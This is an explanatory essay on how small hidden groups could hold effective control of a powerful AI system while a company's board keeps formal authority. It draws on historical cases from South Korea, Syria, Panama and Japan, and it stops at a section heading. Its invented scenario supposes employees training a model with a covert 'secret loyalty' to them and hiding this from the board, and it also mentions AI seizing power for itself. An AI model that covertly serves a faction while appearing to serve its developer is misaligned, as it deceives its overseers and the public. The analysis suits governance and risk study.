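# How small hidden groups could control powerful AI systems while the official leaders stay in place

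## What does it mean to control an AI system from behind a formal office?

A small group can run an institution without holding its top posts. The official leaders keep their titles, chair the meetings and sign the papers, while the group decides what the institution does. This has long happened in courts, cabinets and armies. It could also happen in the companies and government bodies that build and run powerful AI systems, where a few staff may direct a system that does the work of thousands of people.

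A hypothetical company builds one of the most capable AI models in existence. It has a board of directors, a chief executive and a safety committee that must approve each new model. Officially, they make all the important decisions about the model, but six employees actually make them. Two lead the team that trains the model, two manage the computers it runs on, one heads testing, and one drafts the reports that the committee and the board read. The official leaders remain in place and the board still meets, but the six have agreed among themselves what the model should learn to do and what the board should be told about it.

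### How a model is trained, instructed and used

The decisions open to the six depend on how a model acquires its behavior. A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its *model weights*. During training, a program adjusts these numbers repeatedly, first to make the model better at predicting huge quantities of text, and later to make it produce the answers and actions its developer rewards. The finished weights encode the habits that training produced, but even experts cannot identify those habits just by reading the numbers. The people who choose the training examples and rewards therefore determine much of how the model behaves.

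Many developers publish a *behaviour specification*, a written statement of how they intend their models to act and whom the models should obey. Training can accidentally produce a model that doesn't follow the specification, and the people who run the training could also produce one deliberately.

A trained model also takes standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, which it receives before a user's request. A bank might use one to keep its assistant on the subject of banking. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. Retraining takes far more computing and usually more people, so more colleagues could notice it.

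A developer's staff may use a model for months before its public release, or use a version that is never released. This is *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system only inside the organisation that developed it. It can create *exclusive access*, where only a few people can use an AI capability that matters for gaining power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) lists uneven access to the best models among the ways AI could empower one or a few actors far beyond everyone else.

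A *frontier developer* is an organisation, like the invented company, that builds some of the most capable AI systems in existence. An *audit* is an examination of a model, its training data or its developer by people whose job is to find hidden problems. In the worst version of the six-employee case, an auditor would be looking for a *secret loyalty*, meaning that the model covertly works for the six while appearing to serve the company.

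### Formal authority and effective control

*Formal authority* is the decision-making power that law, a charter or a contract gives to an office. *Effective control* is the ability to determine what is actually done, whoever holds the office. The invented company's board has formal authority over the model, but the six have effective control.

Walter Bagehot gave the classic account of such a split in *The English Constitution*, a set of essays from 1865 to 1867. He argued that old constitutions have "dignified" parts, which win the population's reverence, and "efficient" parts, which govern. Queen Victoria headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient one, although ministers were still her servants in name. Over the centuries the constitution had kept what Bagehot called "connected outward sameness, but hidden inner change", so people kept repeating descriptions of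 it that were no longer true.

Bagehot thought the dignified parts of government were useful because they gain the authority that a government needs before it can act: "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." For the same reason, the six employees need the board to stay in place and look as it always has. Investors, regulators and several thousand colleagues cooperate with the company because it has a proper board, and they would be unlikely to take orders from six people with no mandate.

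In Victorian Britain, unlike in the invented company, the real rulers were publicly known, and Parliament could remove them. The Cabinet met behind closed doors, but everyone knew who sat in it. Bagehot called it "a committee wholly secret" and noted that normally nobody kept official minutes. In 1857 voters elected a House of Commons largely to support Lord Palmerston, and within two years it had removed him from office. A body can deliberate in secret and still be accountable, as long as people know who is deciding and can dismiss them.

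Company law offers a closer parallel. Section 251 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* defines a "shadow director" as a person on whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors "are accustomed to act". *Entitlement to National Minimum Wage*, from the tax authority HMRC, describes a shadow director as someone who is not on the formal list of directors but controls the company's activities to a significant extent. The idea goes back to an Act of 1917, and its purpose is to make the people who actually control a company answer for what it does.

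Few people meet the legal definition of a shadow director, which excludes people who only give professional advice, people who exercise a function under legislation, and ministers who give guidance as ministers. The courts have narrowed it further, as *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) explains, by requiring that the directors habitually follow the outsider's instructions and that the outsider control all of them or at least a "governing majority". Lenders and large shareholders seldom qualify, even when they insist on tough terms. In one case the judge thought it significant that the directors "were quite free to take the offer or leave it".

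The duties a shadow director owes the company have been harder to settle. In 2005, a judge doubted that meeting the definition was enough to create a director's duties of loyalty. In 2013, another judge held that a shadow director normally owes a duty of good faith, at least in the instructions he or she gives. Parliament reformed the law in 2015, but Witney thinks the reform made it no clearer.

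The six employees would probably fall outside the definition, because a shadow director tells the board what to do and they do not. They shape what the board knows before it decides and what happens to the model afterwards, while the directors believe that they have governed. A group can therefore have effective control by keeping officeholders badly informed, even if they don't take orders from it.

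### Four tests

Influence behind the scenes is a normal part of organised life and mostly harmless. The subject here is narrower, and four tests mark it off:

1. The office survives, with its title and legal powers.
2. Other people make its important decisions.
3. Those entitled to know this do not know it.
4. Ordinary procedure, such as a vote, a dismissal or a court order, cannot remove the group.

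An office that meets the first two tests is a *nominal office*. A *covert group* is a small set of people who coordinate to hold effective control and hide this from those entitled to know.

| Case | Office survives | Decisions made elsewhere | Hidden | Safe from ordinary removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly appointed regent | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Founder with a majority of votes | Yes | Often | No | Yes |
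| Influential adviser | Yes | Not while the officeholder can refuse | Sometimes | No |
| Officials who quietly stall an order | Yes | On that order only | Yes | No |
| The six employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while the board is in the dark |

A regent rules openly in a child monarch's name, and the regency normally ends on terms set by law or custom, such as when the monarch comes of age. A founder with most of the votes is a harder case. They can replace any director who objects, so no ordinary procedure inside the company will remove them. But shareholders and regulators can see who holds the votes, and the British reforms of 2015 added a public register of people with significant control over companies. A founder who held the same votes through undisclosed stand-ins would pass all four tests.

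Much of the gossip about hidden power concerns advisers. Dover's *The Deep State* quotes Dominic Cummings, once chief adviser to the British prime minister Boris Johnson, who wrote in 2022 that the country's top civil servant had perhaps 100 or even 1,000 times more "true power" than the average minister. The figure is one combative insider's guess. Even if it were right, the prime minister could still overrule or replace that official, so the case would fail the second and fourth tests. An adviser who controlled everything the prime minister read would be a different case.

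Officials who secretly avoid carrying out an order may well succeed in blocking it, but that gives them a veto on only one matter, and a superior who finds out can move or dismiss them. How much such people matter is uncertain, and *Deconstructing the Deep State* (2018) says that scholars of foreign policy have largely neglected lower-level officials. A lasting veto over a whole field would be more serious, because the group that held it would be making the important decisions. The Norwegian scholar Ola Tunander, whose work Gingeras (2019) recounts in *How the Deep State Came to America*, described coalitions inside the state that "veto" or "fine tune" security policy against elected governments.

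The remaining group, the six, easily passes the first three tests, but the fourth is less clear. Their contracts allow the board to dismiss them all at any time. It doesn't because the reports that would give it a reason come from the six themselves. Their safety depends wholly on concealment, whereas the founder's votes would work just as well if everyone knew about them. Exposure might quickly end the six's control, but it might not if by then nobody else could run the model or trust what it did.

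Three other things resemble hidden control of an AI system but are distinct from it. An open coup fails the first test because its leaders remove the officeholders or suspend the office, and usually announce that they have done so. Margulies notes in the Political Studies Association's *What is a deep state?* that opponents of the Thai leader Thaksin Shinawatra and his movement mounted two coups. People in Bangkok knew by the next morning who was in charge.

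Lobbyists, by contrast, leave decisions with the officeholder. They press legislators, pay for campaigns and sometimes get their way, but the legislator still casts the vote, and voters can punish the legislator for it. Mike Lofgren, a former congressional staffer, called his 2016 book about moneyed influence *The Deep State*, but the lobbyists in it were "hiding mostly in plain sight", a phrase Croce repeats in *Deeper Than the "Deep State"*.

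An AI system that seizes power for itself is a different case, because it pursues its own purposes and no human group holds effective control. In practice, the two cases can be hard to tell apart. Six employees who leave all the work to a model may not know how far they still direct it, and to the board, a model that serves those six could look much like one that serves nobody.

Stead and Hobbs reserve the term "extreme power concentration" for cases in which AI lets a few people severely disempower the majority, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The six are nowhere near that scale. They control one company's model, and what they could do with it is a separate question.

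### Where the term "deep state" came from

Many people know hidden rule as the "deep state". The phrase translates the Turkish *derin devlet*, and a road accident made it famous. On 3 November 1996, a Mercedes hit a truck near Susurluk, Turkey. Three of the car's four occupants died: a former deputy head of the Istanbul police, an ultranationalist hitman on Interpol's wanted list, and the hitman's mistress. *The Rise and Decline of the Turkish Deep State* (2009) identifies the survivor as a member of parliament who led a clan of Kurdish village guards. The scandal revealed that the state had used gangsters as killers in its war against Kurdish insurgents. Many Turks concluded that the real rulers were hidden behind their elected government. It is unknown who coined the phrase. Gingeras reports that some trace it to left-wing commentators before 1996, while one journalist traces it to the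 minister who helped recruit the killers.

The accusation soon became a political weapon. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan promised to root out the deep state, and from 2008 prosecutors charged officers, journalists and politicians with belonging to a secret organisation called Ergenekon. Gingeras writes that it is now clear the prosecutors fabricated evidence.

The phrase "deep state" reached the United States through Peter Dale Scott, a Canadian diplomat turned literature professor, who heard Tunander use it at a conference in Melbourne in 2006 and put it in his book *The Road to 9/11* the next year. In 2008 Scott appeared on Infowars, the radio show of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and the show's contributors took up the term. By February 2017 people in President Trump's circle were using it. In a Monmouth poll in spring 2018, only 37% of respondents had heard of a deep state. When the pollsters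 described it as a group of unelected officials who secretly direct national policy, almost three-quarters believed that it existed.

Scholars have never agreed on what "deep state" means. Demiroz (2025), in *The Origins and Intellectual Structure of the Deep State Literature*, surveyed 64 articles from 2009 to 2024 and found the concept still elusive. Margulies defines it narrowly, as a state body that has great autonomy from elected officials and also claims an authority above the constitution. In his view, American agencies have broken the law but make no such claim. In Turkey, ordinary speakers use the term for criminals who have forced their way into the state. Gingeras (2011), in *In the Hunt for the "Sultans of Smack"*, prefers a broader sense that includes rival factions within the state, which the heroin trade helped to sustain. Cook (2017), in *The Deep State Mirage in Turkey*,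 compares the deep state to dark matter because it is widely believed in but has never been seen.

Conspiracy theorists use the term "deep state" differently. They settle on it as the explanation before events happen, then add members to make it fit, from spies to banks to the press. They also treat anyone who doubts them as further proof, a circular argument that Dover describes in research on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scientific American's *State Secrecy Explains the Origins of the 'Deep State' Conspiracy Theory* traces the suspicion to legitimate worry about the CIA's covert operations in the Cold War. Bureaucrats who resist change are common, but Gingeras doubts that anyone will find proof that one collective has plotted together for decades, through every change of staff and government.

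"Covert group" is a narrower term. It refers to particular people in a particular institution over a known period, so documents and witnesses can confirm or refute claims about it.

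## How have small groups ruled states through other people's offices?

Groups of army officers ran South Korea, Syria and Panama for months or years while someone else held the presidency. Historians can reconstruct much of how they did it because members later wrote memoirs, stood trial or fell out with colleagues who talked. All three groups formed inside the armed forces, where a few well-placed men could move troops and decide whose careers advanced.

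### South Korea: a fraternity of academy classmates

General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961 and ruled until 1979. He kept the army obedient partly by dividing it. According to *Changes in Military Rule*, a history of his government and the next, he let a select group of senior officers accumulate power as long as they stayed loyal to him. They belonged to Hanahoe, the "Group of One", which was supposed to be an informal fraternity. Chun Doo-hwan founded it in 1963, and its other leading member was Roh Tae-woo. Both graduated in the 11th class of the Korea Military Academy, and the society recruited from Gyeongsang, Park's home region in the south-east.

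According to *Hanahoe*, an encyclopedia article on the society, Hanahoe took three or four men from each later academy class, and by the end it included men from as late as the 36th class. At that rate it would have had about a hundred members over thirty years, in an army of more than half a million, though the true total is uncertain. Members looked after one another. Commanders who belonged tended to escape punishment for accidents in their units, and most never had to command a unit on the front line with North Korea.

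By 1979 Chun headed the Defense Security Command, the military intelligence agency. Its agents watched South Korea's officers for signs of disloyalty, so Chun probably knew more than any other general about what his colleagues were doing. In October of that year the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), Kim Jae-kyu, shot Park dead. *Century General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup* (Breen, 2010) recounts that the prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, took over the government and Chun's agency investigated the murder. Chun could now question almost anyone of importance. He had also lost his main competitor, because the KCIA's chief was the murderer.

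On the evening of 12 December 1979, Chun's men arrested the army chief of staff, General Jeong Seung-hwa, without President Choi's authorisation, on the grounds that he had been nearby on the night Park died. *This Month in Korean History* (2024) reports that members of Hanahoe followed Chun's orders that night and mobilised units including the 1st Airborne Special Forces Brigade and the 9th Infantry Division, which Roh commanded. Chun had no authority over these units, but their commanders put loyalty to Hanahoe above the army's chain of command. They moved their troops even though this risked weakening the defence against North Korea.

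Some generals fought back. Jang Tae-wan, who commanded the capital's garrison, rejected the plotters' attempts to win him over and threatened to come after them in a tank. He lost because his own subordinates betrayed him. By most accounts Chun's agency could also listen to the army's telephone lines, so the plotters heard which units their opponents were calling for help. Choi refused for hours to approve Jeong's arrest, insisting on speaking to his defence minister first. He signed the next morning, when Jeong was already in custody.

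Choi remained president for another eight months. In April 1980 Chun became acting head of the KCIA while keeping his army post, which gave him control of both of the country's main intelligence services. On 17 May he forced the cabinet to extend martial law to the whole country. It had already covered everywhere except the island of Jeju, but making it nationwide legally put the commander who enforced it directly under the president and cut out the defence minister. Since Choi couldn't refuse Chun, no civilian was left who could block him. Soldiers closed the universities and banned political activity, and when the city of Gwangju rose in protest, they killed civilians there. *Changes in Military Rule* puts the death toll of Chun's takeover in the hundreds. Choi resigned in August and Chun became president.

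Choi's presidency in those months was clearly nominal, since he signed what Chun's group needed him to sign. It is a weaker example of covert control, because any well-informed person in Seoul could guess after 12 December who was in charge. The society had stayed in the background for sixteen years, but it ruled through Choi's office for only eight months before Chun became president himself.

Hanahoe survived after Chun took the presidency, and its members kept filling the best army posts, including command of the special forces and of Chun's old agency. *Changes in Military Rule* describes Chun's government as a collective leadership around a senior leader, unlike Park's personal rule. Roh succeeded Chun as president in 1988, after winning an election.

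The society lost its position when a president used powers his office had always had. Kim Young-sam, the first civilian president in three decades, took office in February 1993. On 8 March he decided to purge Hanahoe, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Targeting Hanahoe Immediately After 1993 Presidential Inauguration*. He first replaced the army chief of staff and the head of the Defense Security Command. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that a further shake-up could affect 30 more generals and many lower-ranking officers. Kim's spokesman said at the time that no soldier would face punishment and ruled out arresting Chun or Roh.

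That assurance lasted about two years. In 1995 Kim's government prosecuted both former presidents for corruption, mutiny and treason, as *Demilitarizing politics in South Korea* records. It probably helped Kim that he removed the society's officers before the prosecutions began. Officers who expected only to lose their posts had less reason to resist than those who expected prison, and by the time they might have feared prison, the society's members no longer commanded the troops around Seoul.

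Kim also ended the private meetings that presidents had customarily held with the head of the Defense Security Command, and he put the agency under the defence minister, but he did not abolish it. In 2018 a lawmaker published a plan that the agency's staff had drawn up in March 2017, while the Constitutional Court was deciding whether to remove President Park Geun-hye. If the court kept her in office and large protests followed, the agency planned to bypass the normal chain of command and use armoured troops and special forces to take over Seoul, including the National Assembly and the media. The purge had broken up Hanahoe more than twenty years earlier, but the agency its members had worked from was still there for others to use.

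### Syria: a committee hidden from its own party

From 1958 to 1961, Syria and Egypt formed a single state, the United Arab Republic, under the Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Nasser made the Ba'ath Party, which stood for Arab unity and socialism, dissolve its Syrian branch. Some of the party's officers, by then stationed in Cairo, secretly formed the Syrian group, which became known as the Military Committee.

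*Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria* dates the Committee's founding to early 1960 and names five original members. Muhammad Umran, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad were Alawis, and Ahmad al-Mir and Abd al-Karim al-Jundi were Ismailis. Both communities are small religious minorities in a mainly Sunni country. The highest-ranking of the five was a lieutenant colonel, and Assad was only a captain. The same history lists ten members by March 1963 and fifteen that summer, when the Committee stopped growing. Sorby (2010), in *The Ascendancy of the Baʿth in Syria (1963-1966)*, counts fourteen by March. In another article, Sorby places the founding in 1959 and says the officers kept it secret even from the party's leadership. Such disagreements are to be expected, since a secret group had good reason not to keep records.

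Secrets were easy to keep from the party's leaders. The founders, Michel Aflaq and Salah al-Din al-Bitar, didn't know the names of the party's supporters in the army because they had left army contacts to a colleague who broke with them after 1961. Mansur al-Atrash, a civilian member, later admitted that he and others had naïvely expected the officers to obey the party out of conviction.

When Syria left the union in 1961, its new government dismissed scores of Ba'athist officers. The Committee was too weak to act alone, so it joined with Nasser's supporters, who wanted to restore the union, and independents around Colonel Ziyad al-Hariri. Together they overthrew the government on 8 March 1963. The Ba'ath Party's civilian members barely knew a coup was coming and took no part in it.

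The victors set up a National Council of the Revolutionary Command, which held supreme authority. Country Studies' *Neo-Baath Dominance, 1963-66* calls it "largely anonymous". Only three of its first ten officers were Ba'athists. Its president, Lu'ayy al-Atasi, who was also commander-in-chief, was an independent whom Sorby dismisses as insignificant. The Committee would have looked like a junior partner to anyone judging the new government by its titles.

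But the Committee's members were collecting a different sort of post. Historians generally agree that the Ba'athist officers went after field commands while Nasser's supporters settled for prestigious jobs with few soldiers attached. One member of the party even claimed that it threatened to expel officers who accepted desk jobs. By November 1963, on Sorby's account, the Committee held the commands that mattered for making or stopping a coup:

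- Assad commanded the air force.
- Umran led the 70th Armoured Brigade, the army's strongest unit, which was stationed in Damascus.
- Hamad Ubayd led another armoured brigade, the 5th.
- Salim Hatum led the commando battalion that guarded army headquarters and the broadcasting station.
- Jundi commanded the artillery.
- Ahmad Suwaydani ran military intelligence.
- Jadid was chief of staff.

The Committee also ran a secretive network of Ba'athist officers, with hundreds of supporters spread through all the regiments and concentrated around Damascus. It made room for them by purging the army after the coup, when the new rulers dismissed up to 700 officers and filled at least half of the vacancies with Alawis, often relatives or acquaintances of Committee members. Through this network, the Committee's fifteen members could learn what was happening in almost any barracks and have their wishes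 carried out there.

The Committee's partners soon lost power. Within weeks it had driven out the defence minister, who supported Nasser, and scores of officers who shared his views. In July the remaining Nasser supporters attempted their own coup, and about 800 people were killed or wounded as the Committee's side put it down. Hariri and Atasi soon lost their posts too.

The next head of state was Amin al-Hafiz, whom the officers had brought back from a posting as military attaché in Argentina. *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria* describes him as the "Sunni straw man" the Committee needed in 1963. He was senior to its founders and came from the Sunni majority, so he was a more acceptable public face than they were. He joined the Committee that summer and gained power of his own. By 1965 he was prime minister, chairman of the Presidential Council and head of the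 party in Syria, and he was building a following among Sunni officers.

Nasser had faced the same difficulty after Egypt's coup of 1952. He chose a popular general, Mohammed Neguib, to front the new government and hoped that Neguib would leave the decisions to him, but Neguib refused. When Neguib resigned in February 1954, his supporters in the streets and the army brought him back, and Nasser needed weeks of manoeuvring to regain control. An officeholder chosen for his public standing may be able to use it against the group that chose him.

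#### How the Committee captured the party

Meanwhile, the Committee took over the Ba'ath Party from inside. The party had a Regional Command for Syria and a formally superior National Command, which claimed to lead the party across the Arab world. Aflaq and Bitar were strongest in the National Command. After the coup they recognised the Committee as the party's only military organisation and let it manage its own affairs. In February 1964 the Committee demanded and got seven of the fifteen seats on the Regional Command, which then won the power to appoint the heads of the party's branches. It used this power to replace Aflaq's supporters with its own.

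Aflaq's National Command eventually suspended the Regional Command and declared its actions illegal. The National Command's members still had formal authority, but Sorby writes that they quickly discovered the Committee controlled the Syrian party too completely for them to oust it.

By 1965 the Committee was splitting between Hafiz and Jadid. Hafiz forced Jadid to resign as chief of staff. Jadid then worked through the Regional Command, where he was deputy secretary. When Hafiz blocked Jadid's attempt to transfer unreliable officers, Jadid found an old law that gave this power to the defence minister. The minister had recently switched to Jadid's side.

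In December the National Command dissolved the Regional Command and made Bitar prime minister. Bitar then announced that he would transfer the officers hostile to his government, which warned them while they still commanded the key units. On 23 February 1966 they carried out the bloodiest of Syria's coups in seventeen years. They imprisoned Hafiz and Bitar, among others, and the new leaders later condemned the party's two founders to death.

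Jadid could have made himself president, but he chose to be assistant secretary-general of the Regional Command, a party committee. Under the new rules, the committee appointed and dismissed the head of state, the prime minister and the cabinet. Nureddin al-Atasi, a doctor, became head of state, and another doctor became prime minister. Atasi also headed the Regional Command, so Jadid was his deputy on paper, but Jadid controlled the committee and, through it, the state's offices.

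Jadid never controlled all of the armed forces. *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria* lists seven coup attempts between July 1963 and November 1970, five of them led by current or former members of the Committee. Ubayd tried in March 1966 and Hatum in September. Suwaydani, whom Jadid's government had sacked as chief of staff, tried in August 1968. After each failure, the winners dismissed the loser's followers, about 400 officers in total, including those who had backed Hafiz. Habits such as secret recruitment and loyalty to a patron had made the Committee effective, but they also helped its members plot against each other.

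That left Jadid and Assad. Assad was defence minister and tightened his grip on the army after Syria's defeat by Israel in 1967. Jadid built up a party commando force and the intelligence services as a counterweight. In November 1970 a party congress under Jadid's influence voted to strip Assad of his posts. Assad had Jadid arrested instead, and Jadid died in prison in 1993. Assad took the presidency himself in 1971, ending the use of front men. Umran was shot in 1972 in Lebanon, where he had been living, and many people believe Assad ordered it.

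Much of this history rests on memoirs by people with grudges. Munif al-Razzaz, a major source on the capture of the party, was its secretary-general until the 1966 coup removed him. Mustafa Tlass, a loyal supporter of Assad, accused Jadid of favouring Alawis but did not accuse Assad of the same. The lists of posts and dismissals are easier to trust than the accounts of motive, because rivals who disagreed about much else agree on who commanded which brigade.

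### Panama: a ruler everyone could name

In Panama, it was publicly known that General Omar Torrijos held power behind the presidents. He had ruled since shortly after a military coup in 1968. In 1978 he gave up the post of head of government but kept command of the National Guard, the country's army and police. An assembly then elected the man he recommended, Arístides Royo, as president. Royo was the only candidate and won 452 of 465 votes.

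Torrijos died in a plane crash in 1981, and the Guard's senior officers competed to replace him. Manuel Noriega, who had run its intelligence branch for more than a decade, won and took command in August 1983. That year the Guard became the Panama Defense Forces, with about 16,300 personnel in an army, a navy, an air force and a police force. Noriega and a small general staff directed all of it. Because the police were part of the military, a president who wanted to investigate the military would have had to ask it to investigate itself. Panama had six presidents during Noriega's six years in command.

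Nicolás Ardito Barletta, an economist with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, was the military's preferred candidate in Panama's election of May 1984. Officially he beat the veteran politician Arnulfo Arias by 1,713 votes, 300,748 to 299,035. Arias's supporters accused the military of falsifying the count, and a good deal of later testimony supports them. Barletta therefore owed his office to the military he was supposed to command.

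Barletta lasted less than a year as president. In September 1985 Hugo Spadafora, a former deputy health minister who had accused Noriega of drug trafficking, was found beheaded near the Costa Rican border. Witnesses had seen soldiers detain him. Barletta, who was visiting New York, spoke of setting up an independent investigation. Officers called him home and kept him at their headquarters for hours until he agreed to resign. The first vice-president, Eric Arturo Delvalle, succeeded him, as the constitution provided.

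In February 1988 prosecutors in Florida charged Noriega with drug trafficking, and on 25 February Delvalle went on television to dismiss him, which Barletta had not tried to do. Delvalle named Noriega's chief of staff, Colonel Marcos Justine, as the replacement, but Justine refused the job. Within hours the Legislative Assembly, where Noriega's allies had a majority, voted to remove Delvalle. The education minister, Manuel Solís Palma, became acting president the next day. The United States continued to recognise Delvalle as president, although he had no government in Panama.

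The dismissal failed because Delvalle needed other people to act on it. The officer he appointed had to accept, soldiers had to obey the new commander, and the Assembly had to let the change happen. Each of them had more to fear from Noriega than from the president. Even a powerful president could face this problem. In 1962 Nasser tried to limit the influence of his army chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who resigned in open defiance. Senior officers gathered at headquarters and threatened mutiny. Nasser took Amer back and made him vice-president, according to *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria*.

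No Panamanian president removed Noriega. In May 1989 his government annulled an election that the opposition had plainly won, and in October he survived a coup attempt by some of his own officers. American troops invaded on 20 December, and Noriega surrendered two weeks later. The new government disbanded the Defense Forces in 1990.

### How much secrecy did they need?

Noriega's rule fails the third of the four tests for covert control, since voters, diplomats and foreign journalists all knew who ran Panama. He did hide who had killed Spadafora, how the votes had been counted and where his money came from, but these secrets mattered less to his survival than one might expect. In June 1987 his former second-in-command, Roberto Díaz Herrera, whom he had pushed into retirement, publicly accused him of rigging the 1984 election and arranging Spadafora's murder. Large protests followed. Noriega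 lost much of his standing, and in time his American support, but he kept control of Panama for another two and a half years.

By contrast, the five officers in Cairo in 1960 commanded nothing in Syria, and Nasser's security services watched officers closely. Secrecy was their only protection, because if someone had exposed them, a few arrests or bad postings would have finished the Committee. By the end of 1963 they had armoured brigades, and it hardly mattered that Syrians could see who was becoming powerful. Chun's group went through a similar change on the night of 12 December, when its plan stopped depending on surprise and came to depend on the troops in Seoul.

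So a group needs secrecy mainly while the people it deceives could still stop it, and whom it hides from matters more than how many people know. Park knew about Hanahoe and protected it, which made the society safer. The people it had to keep ignorant in December 1979 were a president, an army chief and a handful of loyal commanders. The six employees of the invented AI company resemble the officers in Cairo far more than Noriega, because they too have only concealment to protect them.

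| Group | Access | Secrecy | Institutional base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanahoe, South Korea | Intelligence on fellow officers, the inquiry into Park's murder, members commanding key units | Park knew of the society; the plotters hid their plan from Choi and the army chief | Defense Security Command, later the KCIA as well |
| Military Committee, Syria | Field commands, military intelligence, appointments in the army and party | Hidden even from party leaders at first; much less so after 1963 | A network of officers in every regiment, then the party's Regional Command |
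| Noriega and his staff, Panama | Intelligence files, police and army, allies in the Assembly | Rule was open; particular crimes were hidden | Panama Defense Forces |

### The groups missing from the record

This section includes these three groups because they succeeded and were later discovered, so they are a poor guide to how often such attempts work. Historians would find little evidence of a group of officers who quarrelled and gave up, and none of a group that kept its secret for good. Italy's P2 lodge, a covert network of officials and officers, became known only because police found its membership list while searching for something else.

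Some recorded failures suggest that the features in the table are not enough. In January 1962 the Egyptian authorities arrested Captain Hasan Rif'at, whose secret movement had infiltrated the Republican Guard, a unit close to the president, and planned to use it against Nasser. In April 1954 officers of Egypt's armoured brigades planned to remove Nasser's ruling council while keeping Neguib as president. The authorities discovered the plot one day before it was due to begin, and 26 officers went to prison. Either group might have succeeded with better luck.

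Conditions in the three countries were also unusually favourable to hidden groups. Syria had had repeated coups since 1949, and in South Korea and Panama the army had already seized power once within the careers of the men involved, so officers had seen that troops could decide who governed. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a hidden group can work in suitable conditions than of how often one would arise in an organisation with no such history. To estimate how often, a researcher would need to count all the officers' societies of the period, including those that achieved nothing, and would still miss the ones that hid most successfully.

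## Why rule through someone else's office instead of taking it?

Chun and Assad made themselves president once they could, while Jadid and Noriega never did. A president can give orders openly and doesn't depend on a front man, who may develop ambitions of his own, as Amin al-Hafiz did in Syria. Someone who could take the office but leaves it to somebody else must therefore expect to gain by it.

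The office may carry a legitimacy that the group lacks. Its holder can take the blame when things go wrong, and foreign governments may find it easier to keep dealing with the country if its official leader stays. Leaving the office to an outsider can also prevent fights within the group, because partners who would compete for the title may agree to give it to someone none of them fears.

### The Hōjō regents of Japan

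In 1192 the emperor's court in Kyoto gave Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun, or supreme military commander. He governed from Kamakura, several hundred kilometres to the east, through warriors who had sworn loyalty to him. After he died in 1199, his widow, Hōjō Masako, and her father gained control of the government. In 1203 they deposed her elder son as shogun and installed his younger brother, and her father took a post that became known as regent. In 1219 the younger brother's nephew murdered him, which left Yoritomo's family with no acceptable heir.

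The Hōjō now controlled the shogun's government, but none of them became shogun. They asked the court for an imperial prince to fill the office, and when it refused, they accepted an infant from the Fujiwara, an aristocratic clan that had once ruled as regents for the emperors. He grew up and attracted a following, so in 1244 the Hōjō replaced him with his small son. From 1252 the shoguns were imperial princes, most of whom the Hōjō sent back to Kyoto as adults. The arrangement lasted until 1333.

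Historians usually say the Hōjō ruled as regents rather than shoguns because of their low rank. They were a minor provincial family, and other warrior houses considered themselves their equals or betters. Warriors from those houses had sworn loyalty to the shogun, so they could obey a regent who spoke in his name. If a Hōjō had become shogun, they would have had to serve a family they didn't consider superior, and every rival house might have wondered why it shouldn't have the title instead. Even as regents, the Hōjō fought and destroyed several houses, including the Wada in 1213 and the Miura in 1247.

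The Hōjō treated the throne the same way. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on the country's warriors to overthrow the regent. An army from Kamakura took Kyoto within about a month, and the Hōjō exiled Go-Toba and two other retired emperors. They chose a new emperor but preserved the throne, which was the source of the shogun's title and so, indirectly, of their own position.

Eventually the regent's post became largely nominal too. Hōjō Tokiyori resigned from it in 1256 and went on ruling as head of the family. By the 1320s the family's steward dominated its head. None of this was very secret, so the Hōjō fail the third of the four tests for covert control. But they repeatedly kept offices whose holders they had defeated or could easily remove, because other people's obedience depended on those offices.

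### Armies that leave governing to civilians

The political scientist Steven Cook studied the armies of Egypt, Algeria and Turkey in *Ruling But Not Governing* (2007). In all three countries, officers had built or rebuilt the political system, with parliaments, parties and elections, and then left daily government largely to civilians. The officers kept control of what mattered most to them, such as defence policy, their economic interests and the basic political order.

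Cook argues that civilian institutions protect the army. A government has to set the price of bread, collect taxes and explain unemployment. When civilians do this work, public anger falls mainly on them, and officers can present themselves as guardians of the nation, above politics. The officers can also stay out of most disputes, which helps keep the army united.

The arrangement is vulnerable because people may use the civilian institutions as if they held real power. In December 1991 the Islamic Salvation Front won the first round of Algeria's parliamentary election and was heading for a majority. The army pushed the president to resign in January and cancelled the second round, and a long civil war followed. Turkey's generals used less force in 1997. They presented the Islamist prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, with a list of demands through the National Security Council, where they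 sat with ministers, and he resigned within four months. In both countries the army had to show openly that it held final authority, which the civilian institutions had helped it avoid.

Some armies want to rule openly. In *The Praetorian State and the Praetorian Army* (1969), Amos Perlmutter distinguished "arbitrator" armies from "ruler" armies. An arbitrator army accepts the existing social order and has no political organisation of its own. It steps in to settle a crisis, expects to return to barracks, and may afterwards act as a pressure group behind the scenes. A ruler army rejects the existing order and has no faith in civilian government, so it builds a party or an ideology and plans to stay in power.

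The arbitrator army is more likely than the ruler army to rule through someone else's office, since it wants civilians to govern and mainly needs a veto. But the types describe an army's intentions at one moment, and these can change. Turkey's officers returned power to elected civilians within eighteen months of their 1960 coup, then took it again in 1980. Syria's Military Committee had the ambitions of a ruler army but still used front men for years.

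Foreign governments give armies another reason to put a civilian in front. American law restricts aid to a government when the military has deposed its elected leader in a coup. On 3 July 2013 Egypt's army chief, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The head of the constitutional court became interim president the next day, and the Obama administration avoided deciding whether this was a coup. The administration knew what the army had done, and having a civilian president mostly made it easier to continue a relationship it wanted to keep. In Panama, by contrast, the United States refused to recognise the acting president whom Noriega's allies had installed. A front man therefore helps little abroad if foreign governments have already decided to oppose the people behind him.

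### Why a few people may outspend millions

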